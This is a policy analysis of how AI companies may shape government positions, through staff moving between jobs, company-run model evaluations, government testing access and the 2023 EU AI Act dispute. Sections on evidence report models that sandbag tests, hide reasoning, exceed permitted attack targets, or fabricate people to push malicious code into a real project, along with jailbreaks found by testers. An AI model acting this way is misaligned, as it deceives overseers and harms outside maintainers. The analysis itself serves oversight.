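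Anthropic has also recruited from the other side of politics. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined its board in February 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). In Britain, Rishi Sunak advises Anthropic, and Matt Clifford, who chaired a government research agency, joined the company in September.

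The best-known attempt to bring someone from a frontier developer into the American government was the choice of Collin Burns, which soon failed. Investors have had more success entering government. Common Dreams names Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who now directs the federal personnel office. But investors in startups may not want the same rules as the largest developers, so it would be a mistake to treat these appointments as influence by OpenAI or Anthropic.

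### What officials could earn elsewhere

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000). The Star reports that many of them gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The EU AI Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. Transformer reported that year that technical staff at the top companies could easily earn seven figures. A developer might therefore pay an engineer five times the British maximum or eight times the top European salary, and sometimes far more. There is no similar comparison for policy staff, who probably earn less than engineers.

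The AI Office's newest posts are also temporary. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts, open only to EU citizens, that the Commission can extend to six years in total. Many of these recruits will eventually have to look for other work, perhaps at companies they have supervised.

People also leave for reasons other than money. Wallich, a former UK AISI adviser, complained of rigid promotion rules in an interview for GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Security clearance is also slow, and can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain long from sharing what they know in classified meetings.

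Someone who has already turned down a million dollars to work for a government probably cares less about money than most people do, so a large pay gap doesn't necessarily make officials easy to tempt. But some at UK AISI call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

### What economists found in other fields

A company that hires a former official may be paying for expertise or for contacts in government. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) distinguishes the two by tracking the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, but they had lost a contact. Their revenue fell by 24 percent immediately and stayed down, and it fell more when the senator had been more senior.

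Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 20 percent of their income, or $177,000 a year, when that senator left office, according to a 2010 article by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) says that their income had not already been declining, and that it also fell in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly. Clients were clearly paying for access. But the study measured the lobbyists' income, not the senators' actions, so the clients may have got little for their money.

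The best evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied just over a million patent applications and the examiners who decided them. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications for inventors, and those who did granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

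Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's generosity towards a firm with an equation:

*y* = θ*x* + η + ε

Here *y* is the protection the examiner grants, *x* is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm, and θ (theta) is how strongly that wish affects the decision. The other two terms are what the examiner honestly thinks the firm deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. But an examiner who admires a firm may both want to work there and think well of its applications. Then η would rise with *x*, and the result would look like capture even if θ were zero.

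They have several answers to this. They compared how each examiner treated the future employer and other firms, and how each firm fared with that examiner and with others. The office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from firms they liked. The favours were largest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left were also generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed were not. Patents granted to a future employer also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a sign that the examiner had accepted weaker inventions.

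Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. This suggests officials may favour companies that never hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think such favouritism requires an explicit deal, since a shared understanding would have the same effect. They also warn against concluding that governments should ban such moves, because the hope of a better job may attract talented examiners and make them work harder.

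*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found something quite different among 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

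SEC lawyers who later left for private firms won larger damages where a case involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues on the other measures. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation won 28 percent higher damages than those who joined an average firm. Criminal proceedings and a charge against the chief executive were also each about 7 percent more likely in their cases. deHaan and colleagues think these lawyers were developing or showing off skills that such firms wanted.

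The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, reports exceptions, with some signs of favours when lawyers were based in Washington and when defending firms employed more former SEC lawyers. The study could not include cases that the SEC chose not to bring, where a lawyer could do a future employer the biggest favour. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, thought the study creative but too limited to support meaningful conclusions.

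deHaan and colleagues also looked at movement in the other direction, which is closer to what happens when UK AISI hires from DeepMind. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither consistently tougher nor consistently softer than the rest. This gives no support to the fear that recruits favour their old industry, or to the hope that they see through it better.

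Bank regulators also seem, on the whole, not to win jobs by being lenient. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 career histories from a professional networking site. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency. Lucca and colleagues suggest an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which strict, complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks. If they are right, the danger is that regulators will prefer needlessly complex rules.

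Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015) warns against treating the findings as conclusive. The research compared states and years, so it could have missed favours by individual officials. It also found that regulators were leaving sooner. Of those who started in 1988, 88 percent stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The best educated tended to leave earliest.

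### Why the results differ

The future employers wanted different things. A law firm that files patent applications wants its clients to get patents, so an examiner can please it by granting them. A firm that defends companies against the SEC probably gets more work when the SEC enforces the rules aggressively, and it needs people who know how the SEC wins cases. Banks may like lenient supervisors, but they also need staff who can help them comply with the rules.

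Who sees an official's work also matters. SEC lawyers bring their cases in public, where a good performance impresses future employers. Patent examiners make many routine decisions, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". The examiner's name is on the cover sheet of every letter to the law firm, so the firm can tell which examiners have treated it favorably.

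The results may not conflict, because the researchers made different comparisons. Only Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at how officials treated the firm that later hired them. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers' overall records, and Lucca and colleagues compared whole states. An official could be tough on an industry in general but lenient toward one favoured employer. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a study that found a similar pattern among private-sector credit analysts, in which those who gave generous ratings to companies they later joined were more accurate overall.

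### What carries over to AI

UK AISI and the American centre can't fine developers or take them to court, so their staff have to build reputations by finding faults in AI systems rather than through enforcement, as SEC lawyers do. One UK AISI team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and developers presumably want to hire people who can do that. Career ambition may therefore encourage testers to be tougher on developers.

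The patent study is a better guide to what happens before and after a test. Someone has to choose which dangers to test for, how to word the findings, what to publish and what to tell ministers. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders see few of these choices. There are so few frontier developers that an official who hopes to join one will probably have to judge it first. The temptation is also larger, because an AI engineer could gain much more by moving than a patent examiner earning $75,000 to $104,000, who could expect at most about $160,000 as a newly qualified patent attorney.

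This is a reason for concern about findings on a named developer, but it does not prove that favours occur. Patent examiners make binding decisions, while a favour from UK AISI might amount only to a more mildly worded paragraph. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can order corrective action and impose fines. Its staff can now build the kind of enforcement record that seems to have helped SEC lawyers, but they could also do bigger favours for a future employer.

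The lobbying study applies most closely to policy staff, whom companies may hire partly for their contacts. It implies that these contacts lose much of their value when they leave office, and ties to them may even become a liability. Anthropic hired several former Biden staff in 2025, which annoyed Trump officials working on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. The company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job that June.

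None of the four main studies covers officials who write rules or negotiate with other governments. The nearest evidence is an older study of members of the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting and telecoms regulator (Cohen 1986, cited by Lucca and colleagues). Commissioners who later worked in the industry voted for its side more often in their last year in office. Because commissioners made policy, their behaviour is more relevant to a national position than that of patent examiners, although they had votes and an adviser to a minister doesn't.

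### What data would test it

A proper test would need a full list of staff with their previous and next employers, including those who stayed in government or went to universities. Some agencies already collect part of this information. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that between 2001 and 2010, more than 400 former SEC employees filed statements that they intended to represent someone before the agency.

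Researchers would also need to know which officials evaluated each developer's models. They could then compare an official's findings about a future employer with that official's findings about other developers, and with colleagues' findings about the same model. It would help if institutes assigned officials to developers at random, as the patent office more or less does with applications.

The small number of models makes it very hard to detect whether officials favor developers they hope to join. Suppose that each test has either a good or a bad result for the developer, that 63 percent are normally good (the share of patent applications that succeed), and that an official's hope of a job with the developer raises this to 74 percent. Researchers would need roughly 280 tests by officials who later joined the developer and another 280 by officials who didn't to have an 80 percent chance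 of detecting the difference. UK AISI has tested a little more than 30 models, so researchers would have to study the many smaller decisions within each test, such as which results the institute published and what it changed after the developer saw a draft.

Favours would be harder to tell apart from shared beliefs in AI policy than in the patent study. Patent law firms are fairly alike, so an examiner is unlikely to have strong feelings about one of them. AI developers differ on safety, and an official who agrees with Anthropic's approach may both want to work there and honestly judge its safeguards to be good. Researchers could check whether the official was equally generous to other developers that used the same safeguards.

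For national positions, the most useful evidence would be dated drafts and the date each drafter first discussed a job with a developer. If a drafter's proposals moved closer to what that developer wanted after the job talks began, while the technical evidence and ministers' instructions stayed the same, critics would have a much stronger case than any list of former officials gives them.

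## Who produces the evidence governments rely on

Officials may have to rely on OpenAI's test results even if they have no wish to work for the company. Governments learn what a frontier model can do from four kinds of test. The developer can run its own tests or choose an outside evaluator to run them. A government body can also test the model, either with access the developer has agreed to give or by using a legal power to demand access. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies overwhelm American regulators with technical comments, so information capture, if it occurs in AI policy, is more likely to occur through tests that outsiders can't repeat.

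### Tests that developers run themselves

Developers usually publish a system card, a long report on tests and safeguards, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that Astra had reached Critical, the top level of cyber ability in the company's own risk policy. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

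A company that only wanted to reassure governments would probably not have published news of a dangerous ability, but such news also advertises a capable product. OpenAI also wrote the policy, defined the level, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release.

Some of these decisions are close. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but fell short of the company's next threshold, which covers new weapons of these kinds. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A minister who hears only that the model stayed below the threshold won't know how close it came.

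Outsiders can't easily check such results. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, some of which depended on the company's internal testing software. Developers also make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a test of medical questions 19 days after release because it had set up the test incorrectly. Officials who used the figures before then had no way of knowing about the error.

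Developers also choose which failures to look for, sometimes only after one has happened. After its model attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI warned in the system card that finding no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable everywhere, partly because models can sometimes tell they're being tested.

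### Evaluators that developers choose

Anthropic had METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, test whether its recent models could speed up AI research. Anthropic reported that METR's findings on Fable 5.1 were consistent with its own view that the model remained well below the company's human researchers. OpenAI had the security company Gray Swan test whether malicious instructions hidden in outside material could take control of Astra.

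These evaluators have reputations to protect, so a finding from METR deserves more weight than the same finding from Anthropic alone. But the developer still decides who looks at the model and what they can see. The MP Liam Byrne's complaint about redacted evidence also concerned an outside evaluator. The phrase "consistent with" is Anthropic's summary of METR's work, and a government can't tell from a summary what an evaluator asked for and didn't get.

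Evaluators chosen in this way may soon matter more. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House that includes independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitment. President Trump told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody come in and examine such complex models. His remark comes close to treating the companies' greater knowledge as a reason to let them check themselves.

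### Tests on borrowed access

Government testers can choose what to investigate, but in Britain and the United States they need developers to give them access to the models. On May 5, 2026, the American centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them in general terms. A spokesperson told Axios that the centre's 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated agreements (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). UK AISI's arrangements grew out of a testing agreement at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and it also announced a partnership with Microsoft on May 5, 2026.

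Neither government has published full terms. Most of what is known about the depth of Britain's access comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises the company's account.

| Term | American centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | From Anthropic, versions from several stages of development, including some configurations closed to the public |
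| Length of test | No public minimum | No public minimum |
| Depth of access | Testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies | From Anthropic, internal security information and data on the filters that block dangerous requests |
| Right to publish | Not public | Not public |
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary |

By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer.

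The missing detail about test length matters because testers find more weaknesses when they have more time. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break through one model's safeguards as the other's. If the weaker safeguards took 15 minutes to break through, the stronger ones would take ten hours. A tester with one working day for each model would report that the stronger one was secure, but the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

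What UK AISI publishes is a little clearer than the terms governing publication. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations from the institute, alongside results from 22 unnamed models. Ministers and the public can use anonymous results to judge how the whole field is doing, but not to identify which developer's assurances have turned out to be wrong. Another government would want to know that before relying on the developer. The institute might lose its access if it named companies, though there is no public evidence that any developer has threatened this.

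### When another government controls the access

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, the first time it had left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release tests. A reason emerged later that month. The White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request became public two days after the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

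An American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said it had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which was also available only to selected American organisations. So either the policy was new or officials had not applied it strictly before.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. Developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published by the Straits Times.

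This episode suggests that the companies are not solely to blame for governments' dependence, because a foreign government had asked them to withhold the models. It is also a small test of whether losing evidence softens a national position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI as its access returned. Even if the loss of access had frightened ministers, it had not stopped them from planning something that Trump was likely to dislike. But the interruption lasted only weeks, and outsiders don't know what Britain said privately to end it.

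### A framework that only the companies have read

Companies also helped set the terms on which the American government now sees their models. President Trump's June order gave three agencies 60 days to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. By early July the government was negotiating with the companies over standards for releasing such models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*).

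*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a draft that the White House rejected in May. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners could have it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

The government therefore moved 60 of the 76 days that separated its draft from what those officials wanted. Carpenter and Moss tell investigators to look for this kind of shift, and the earlier draft and the industry's request are rarely both available. But the shift alone doesn't meet their standard. Nobody has shown that the industry's request caused it, and it isn't clear that 90 days would have served the public better. The government may have decided that a model that can find security flaws should reach the people defending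 computer networks sooner.

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models in August and went through it with companies at staff meetings. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House didn't plan to publish the text (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*), and it still hadn't done so on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework covers only closed models, which their developers tightly control, and not models that anyone can download (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026).

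Keeping the cyber tests secret is easy to justify, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. It is less clear why the rules on confidentiality, access and conflicts between the parties should also be secret. The participating companies know what they agreed to, but Congress, rival companies and allied governments mostly don't. Axios couldn't establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

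The order could leave the companies knowing less than the government in one respect. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). Because the American centre has also stopped publishing its assessments, other countries may hear in negotiations that a model is safe or dangerous without being able to see why.

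### What the EU can demand

The EU is the main example of a government that can compel evidence. If a developer's documents aren't enough, the AI Act lets the Commission request access to the model's source code or appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has been able to use these powers for only a few months, so little is known yet about how they work in practice.

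Much of the EU's evidence will still come from documents that companies write. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what developers can do to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies, while others must show this another way.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office ran the process and invited comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which annoyed groups that monitor lobbying.

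The drafters released three versions between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text in July 2025, more than two months late. Anyone can compare these drafts to see where the rules became weaker or stricter, which is rarely possible with a negotiating position. But the comparison doesn't show who persuaded the drafters, because developers and their critics sometimes objected to the same clause.

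Most of the leading American developers signed that summer. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers models that could cause severe harm on a large scale, and it makes companies responsible for three kinds of document:

- a safety framework, which explains how the company will identify and limit severe risks and defines the levels of risk at which it will act;
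- a model report, which gives the test results for a particular model and the company's reasons for thinking its risks acceptable;
- reports on serious incidents.

The AI Office normally receives the model report by the time the model goes on the market. The Code also calls for companies to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The company chooses the evaluator. The public may see only a summary of the framework and report, and only if publication would help people assess or reduce the risks.

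So the Office will often start from the company's thresholds, the company's tests and an evaluator the company picked, much as a reader of a system card does. Unlike that reader, it can ask for more information and punish a false answer. These powers may make the reports more honest even if the Office rarely tests a model itself, provided developers believe that it could. The Office has only 40 people working on AI safety, so developers may not keep believing this. Other governments would face the same shortage of staff if they gained compulsory access, as some have proposed.

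### What government testers found

Voluntary access has still produced findings that the companies did not have. Developers test their models first and have good reason to fix any holes they find, so a government team mostly finds what the developers missed. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In earlier work with both companies on safeguards against biological weapons, AISI found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards on many different requests.

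Neither company's card lists a vulnerability found by the American centre. The centre may have found less, or its findings may have been classified. The two bodies have an agreement to share research and testing, so work by one may have helped the other. Companies write the system cards, so they also chose which of the government testers' findings to include.

After Mythos 5 had reached its first users, UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in tests where they had internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were switched off. It recorded 19 such actions across ten of the 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

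According to Ticong, Anthropic accepted that failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident. The company tightened its containment and monitoring, and paused some outside cyber testing. A pause was sensible after a model had interfered with a real project, but it meant that an embarrassing finding led, for a time, to less outside testing. If a developer paused testing for worse reasons, a government that can't compel access would be unable to make it resume.

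In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 percent. UK AISI saw unauthorised actions in about 8 percent of its runs. The results can't be compared directly, because UK AISI's runs included other models and a different set of tasks, but they are a reason not to assume that a company's tests always produce the more reassuring result.

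UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, which would mean that the danger is shrinking and governments have less need of an agreement about it. The other is that the models have become more aware of being tested, which would mean that the tests are becoming less informative and governments may need an agreement more. A country without its own testers would have to choose which explanation to believe.

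### How a test can decide a national position

Suppose that if a new model can complete more than 30 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, ministers will argue for an international duty to notify other governments about it. The developer gives the model one attempt at each attack and reports that it completed 20. Ministers therefore tell their delegation not to ask for notification. A team with more resources then tests the same model, allows three attempts at each attack, and finds that it completes 45. If ministers had seen that result first, they would have told the delegation to argue for notification.

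Both results can be accurate. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The true figure would usually be a little lower, because the model will fail at some attacks however often it tries. An expert would therefore have predicted roughly 45 percent from the developer's result. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, since with 100 attacks the margin of error is about 8 points for the lower figure and 10 for the higher.

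The right result for ministers to use depends on which attackers they are worried about. Hackers working for a hostile state can try again after a failure, so the 45 percent result from three attempts is the better guide to what they could do. It is less useful for an attacker who would be exposed by the first failure. If officials set the 30 percent threshold with a single attempt in mind, a result from three attempts doesn't show that the model has crossed it. Ministers should therefore decide how to run the test when they set the threshold, before anyone knows the result.

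A government that has run both the developer's test and a better-resourced one on earlier models can also correct for the weakness of the developer's test. If the better-resourced test has usually given about 2.25 times the developer's figure, as it does here, a threshold of 30 percent on the better-resourced test corresponds to about 13 percent on the developer's. The reported 20 percent would then have been enough to argue for notification. The ratio might change with the next model, but even occasional access to models would help officials interpret company results when they can't get access.

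The software that connects an AI model to a test, called an adapter, can greatly change the model's score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI models solve unfamiliar puzzles, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 63 percent on one of its benchmarks and 99 percent with a new adapter. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model was the same in both cases.

In the invented example, whether this was capture would depend partly on what the developer knew. If it had also run the test with three attempts and shown ministers only the lower figure, that would be evidence of the intent that Carpenter and Moss require. The delegation would have left for the talks with the same instructions, without this evidence of intent, if the developer had never run the three-attempt test and no official had thought to ask how many attempts the model was given.

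## Whether company influence reaches the negotiating table

To show that companies shaped a national position, an investigator needs to know what the companies asked for, what the government's own experts advised, what the government then argued for, and what else could explain why its position matched the companies' requests. At least one of these is usually secret. The best-documented case is the dispute over the EU's AI Act in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for the most general AI models out of the law. Much of the argument took place in public, and in May 2026 a French parliamentary inquiry questioned two founders of the French developer Mistral under oath.

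### How France's position changed

EU governments negotiate laws among themselves in the Council, and then with the European Parliament. France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes the draft text for the AI Act that France circulated on 13 May. The draft covered general-purpose AI systems that someone might use for a purpose the Act classed as high-risk, and it gave their makers some of the duties for high-risk systems. The country chairing the Council is supposed to look for compromises, so the draft may not be exactly what France wanted.

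Cédric O, then the French digital minister, left office within a week. Earlier that year he had told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. The quotation comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels.

In April 2023, O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy. He advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of his evidence to the inquiry. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in summer 2023 and put him in charge of EU relations. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger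 Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty".

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models, the large models on which companies build products such as ChatGPT. Talks on the EU AI Act broke down on 9 November. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reports that France, Germany and Italy suddenly reversed their position under pressure from national AI companies, and that Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that as he left the room he would have put the chance of a deal at 10 percent at most.

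The three governments' alternative became public ten days later. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* gives more detail.

| Text | What it asked of developers | Force |
|---|---|---|
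| French presidency proposal, May 2022 | Some high-risk duties, if their systems might have high-risk uses | Binding |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Duties on the developers themselves, including checks on fundamental rights | Binding |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Technical data sheets, results of bias studies and a list of intended uses | Code of conduct, with penalties only after repeated breaches |
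| Deal of December 2023 | Transparency from most developers, and heavier duties above a threshold of computing power | Binding, with fines |

The three governments lost on the main point, since the duties are binding, but most of Parliament's proposals were dropped in a final 36-hour session. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was then the only model above the threshold. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points out that Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released that December, outperformed the original ChatGPT but still fell below the threshold. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". The head of Aleph Alpha, Mistral's German counterpart, was also satisfied.

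### What the companies did

Mistral had unusual access to senior officials for a company with 22 employees. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department. Representatives of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also had dinner with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard "the highest instance of the state" announce a policy based on it the next. He didn't say which announcement he meant, so his remark is better evidence of access than of influence on the AI Act.

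Macron's wording also matches Mensch's. On 16 November Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Mensch arguing that the law should regulate usage, and that nobody regulates the C programming language on the grounds that it can be used to write malware. The next day Macron told a start-up event that the Act should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to the Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). But this argument was older than Mistral. The Act had classified AI by use from the beginning, as had the French text of 2022, so Macron could have got the idea without Mensch.

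The lobbying in Germany is documented. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. The watchdog LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers containing the demand that the law cover AI applications but not models, and the German government took up this point. In October, a few weeks before the reversal, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss working together on AI.

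In 2023 the French government had no body of in-house experts like UK AISI. The nearest equivalent was a committee on generative AI set up by the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, whose members included O, Mensch, Meta and Google. It published its report in March 2024, three months after the deal. The contrary opinions ministers heard came largely from outside government. AI experts warned the German government in late November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure, and an article in Le Monde (2023) argued that such models could bring a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents.

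### Cédric O and the ethics authority

In the French Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position on the Act, "attempting to weaken it", as PYMNTS reported. O's shares in Mistral had reportedly earned him €23 million.

France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) vets the jobs that ministers take in the three years after they leave office. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* describes the HATVP's original ruling on O as a ban on lobbying and on owning shares in the technology sector, and Corporate Europe Observatory gives a similar account. If the ban was that broad, it is hard to see how he could have held a stake in Mistral.

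Two later rulings, neither concerning Mistral, suggest that it may have been narrower. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) let O join the board of Solocal, a digital services company, and HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) let him run an education technology start-up and own 49.5 percent of it. Both rulings barred him from approaching ministers who had served alongside him, his former advisers still in public posts, and, until May 2025, the departments that had worked for him. The September ruling also barred the start-up from investing in companies that O had supervised or handled contracts for as a minister, but not in technology companies generally.

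If the original ruling used the same terms, it had two large gaps. The French President isn't a member of the government, so O could have gone on talking to Macron. The criminal offence behind the limits on shareholding applies to companies that a minister dealt with in office, but Mistral was founded 11 months after O left. The HATVP applied the same reasoning to the education start-up, which couldn't have benefited from his decisions because it didn't exist when he made them.

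The HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on Cédric O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). No finding against him is known.

O told the inquiry in 2026 that his positions had not changed by "one iota". He said he objected to provisions introduced in September 2023, well after he left office, that regulated powerful models whatever people used them for. He compared this to regulating hammers instead of forbidding people to hit one another. The French text of 2022 supports his claim of consistency, because it also depended on how people might use a system. He also regretted the delay to the Act's duties on high-risk uses, although those duties would cost his new company money. But Parliament had voted for duties on developers in June, three months before the date he gave, and he was now organising companies against regulation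 after calling for more of it as a minister. He may have kept the same reasoning but changed his priorities.

O was not an AI researcher. The PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research centre, lists his background as a business degree, political posts and a period managing production for the aerospace company Safran. Mistral already had plenty of people to explain its models to ministers, but O could add knowledge of the government and its leaders. A rule aimed only at technical experts from AI companies would not have covered him.

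### Industrial policy as the explanation

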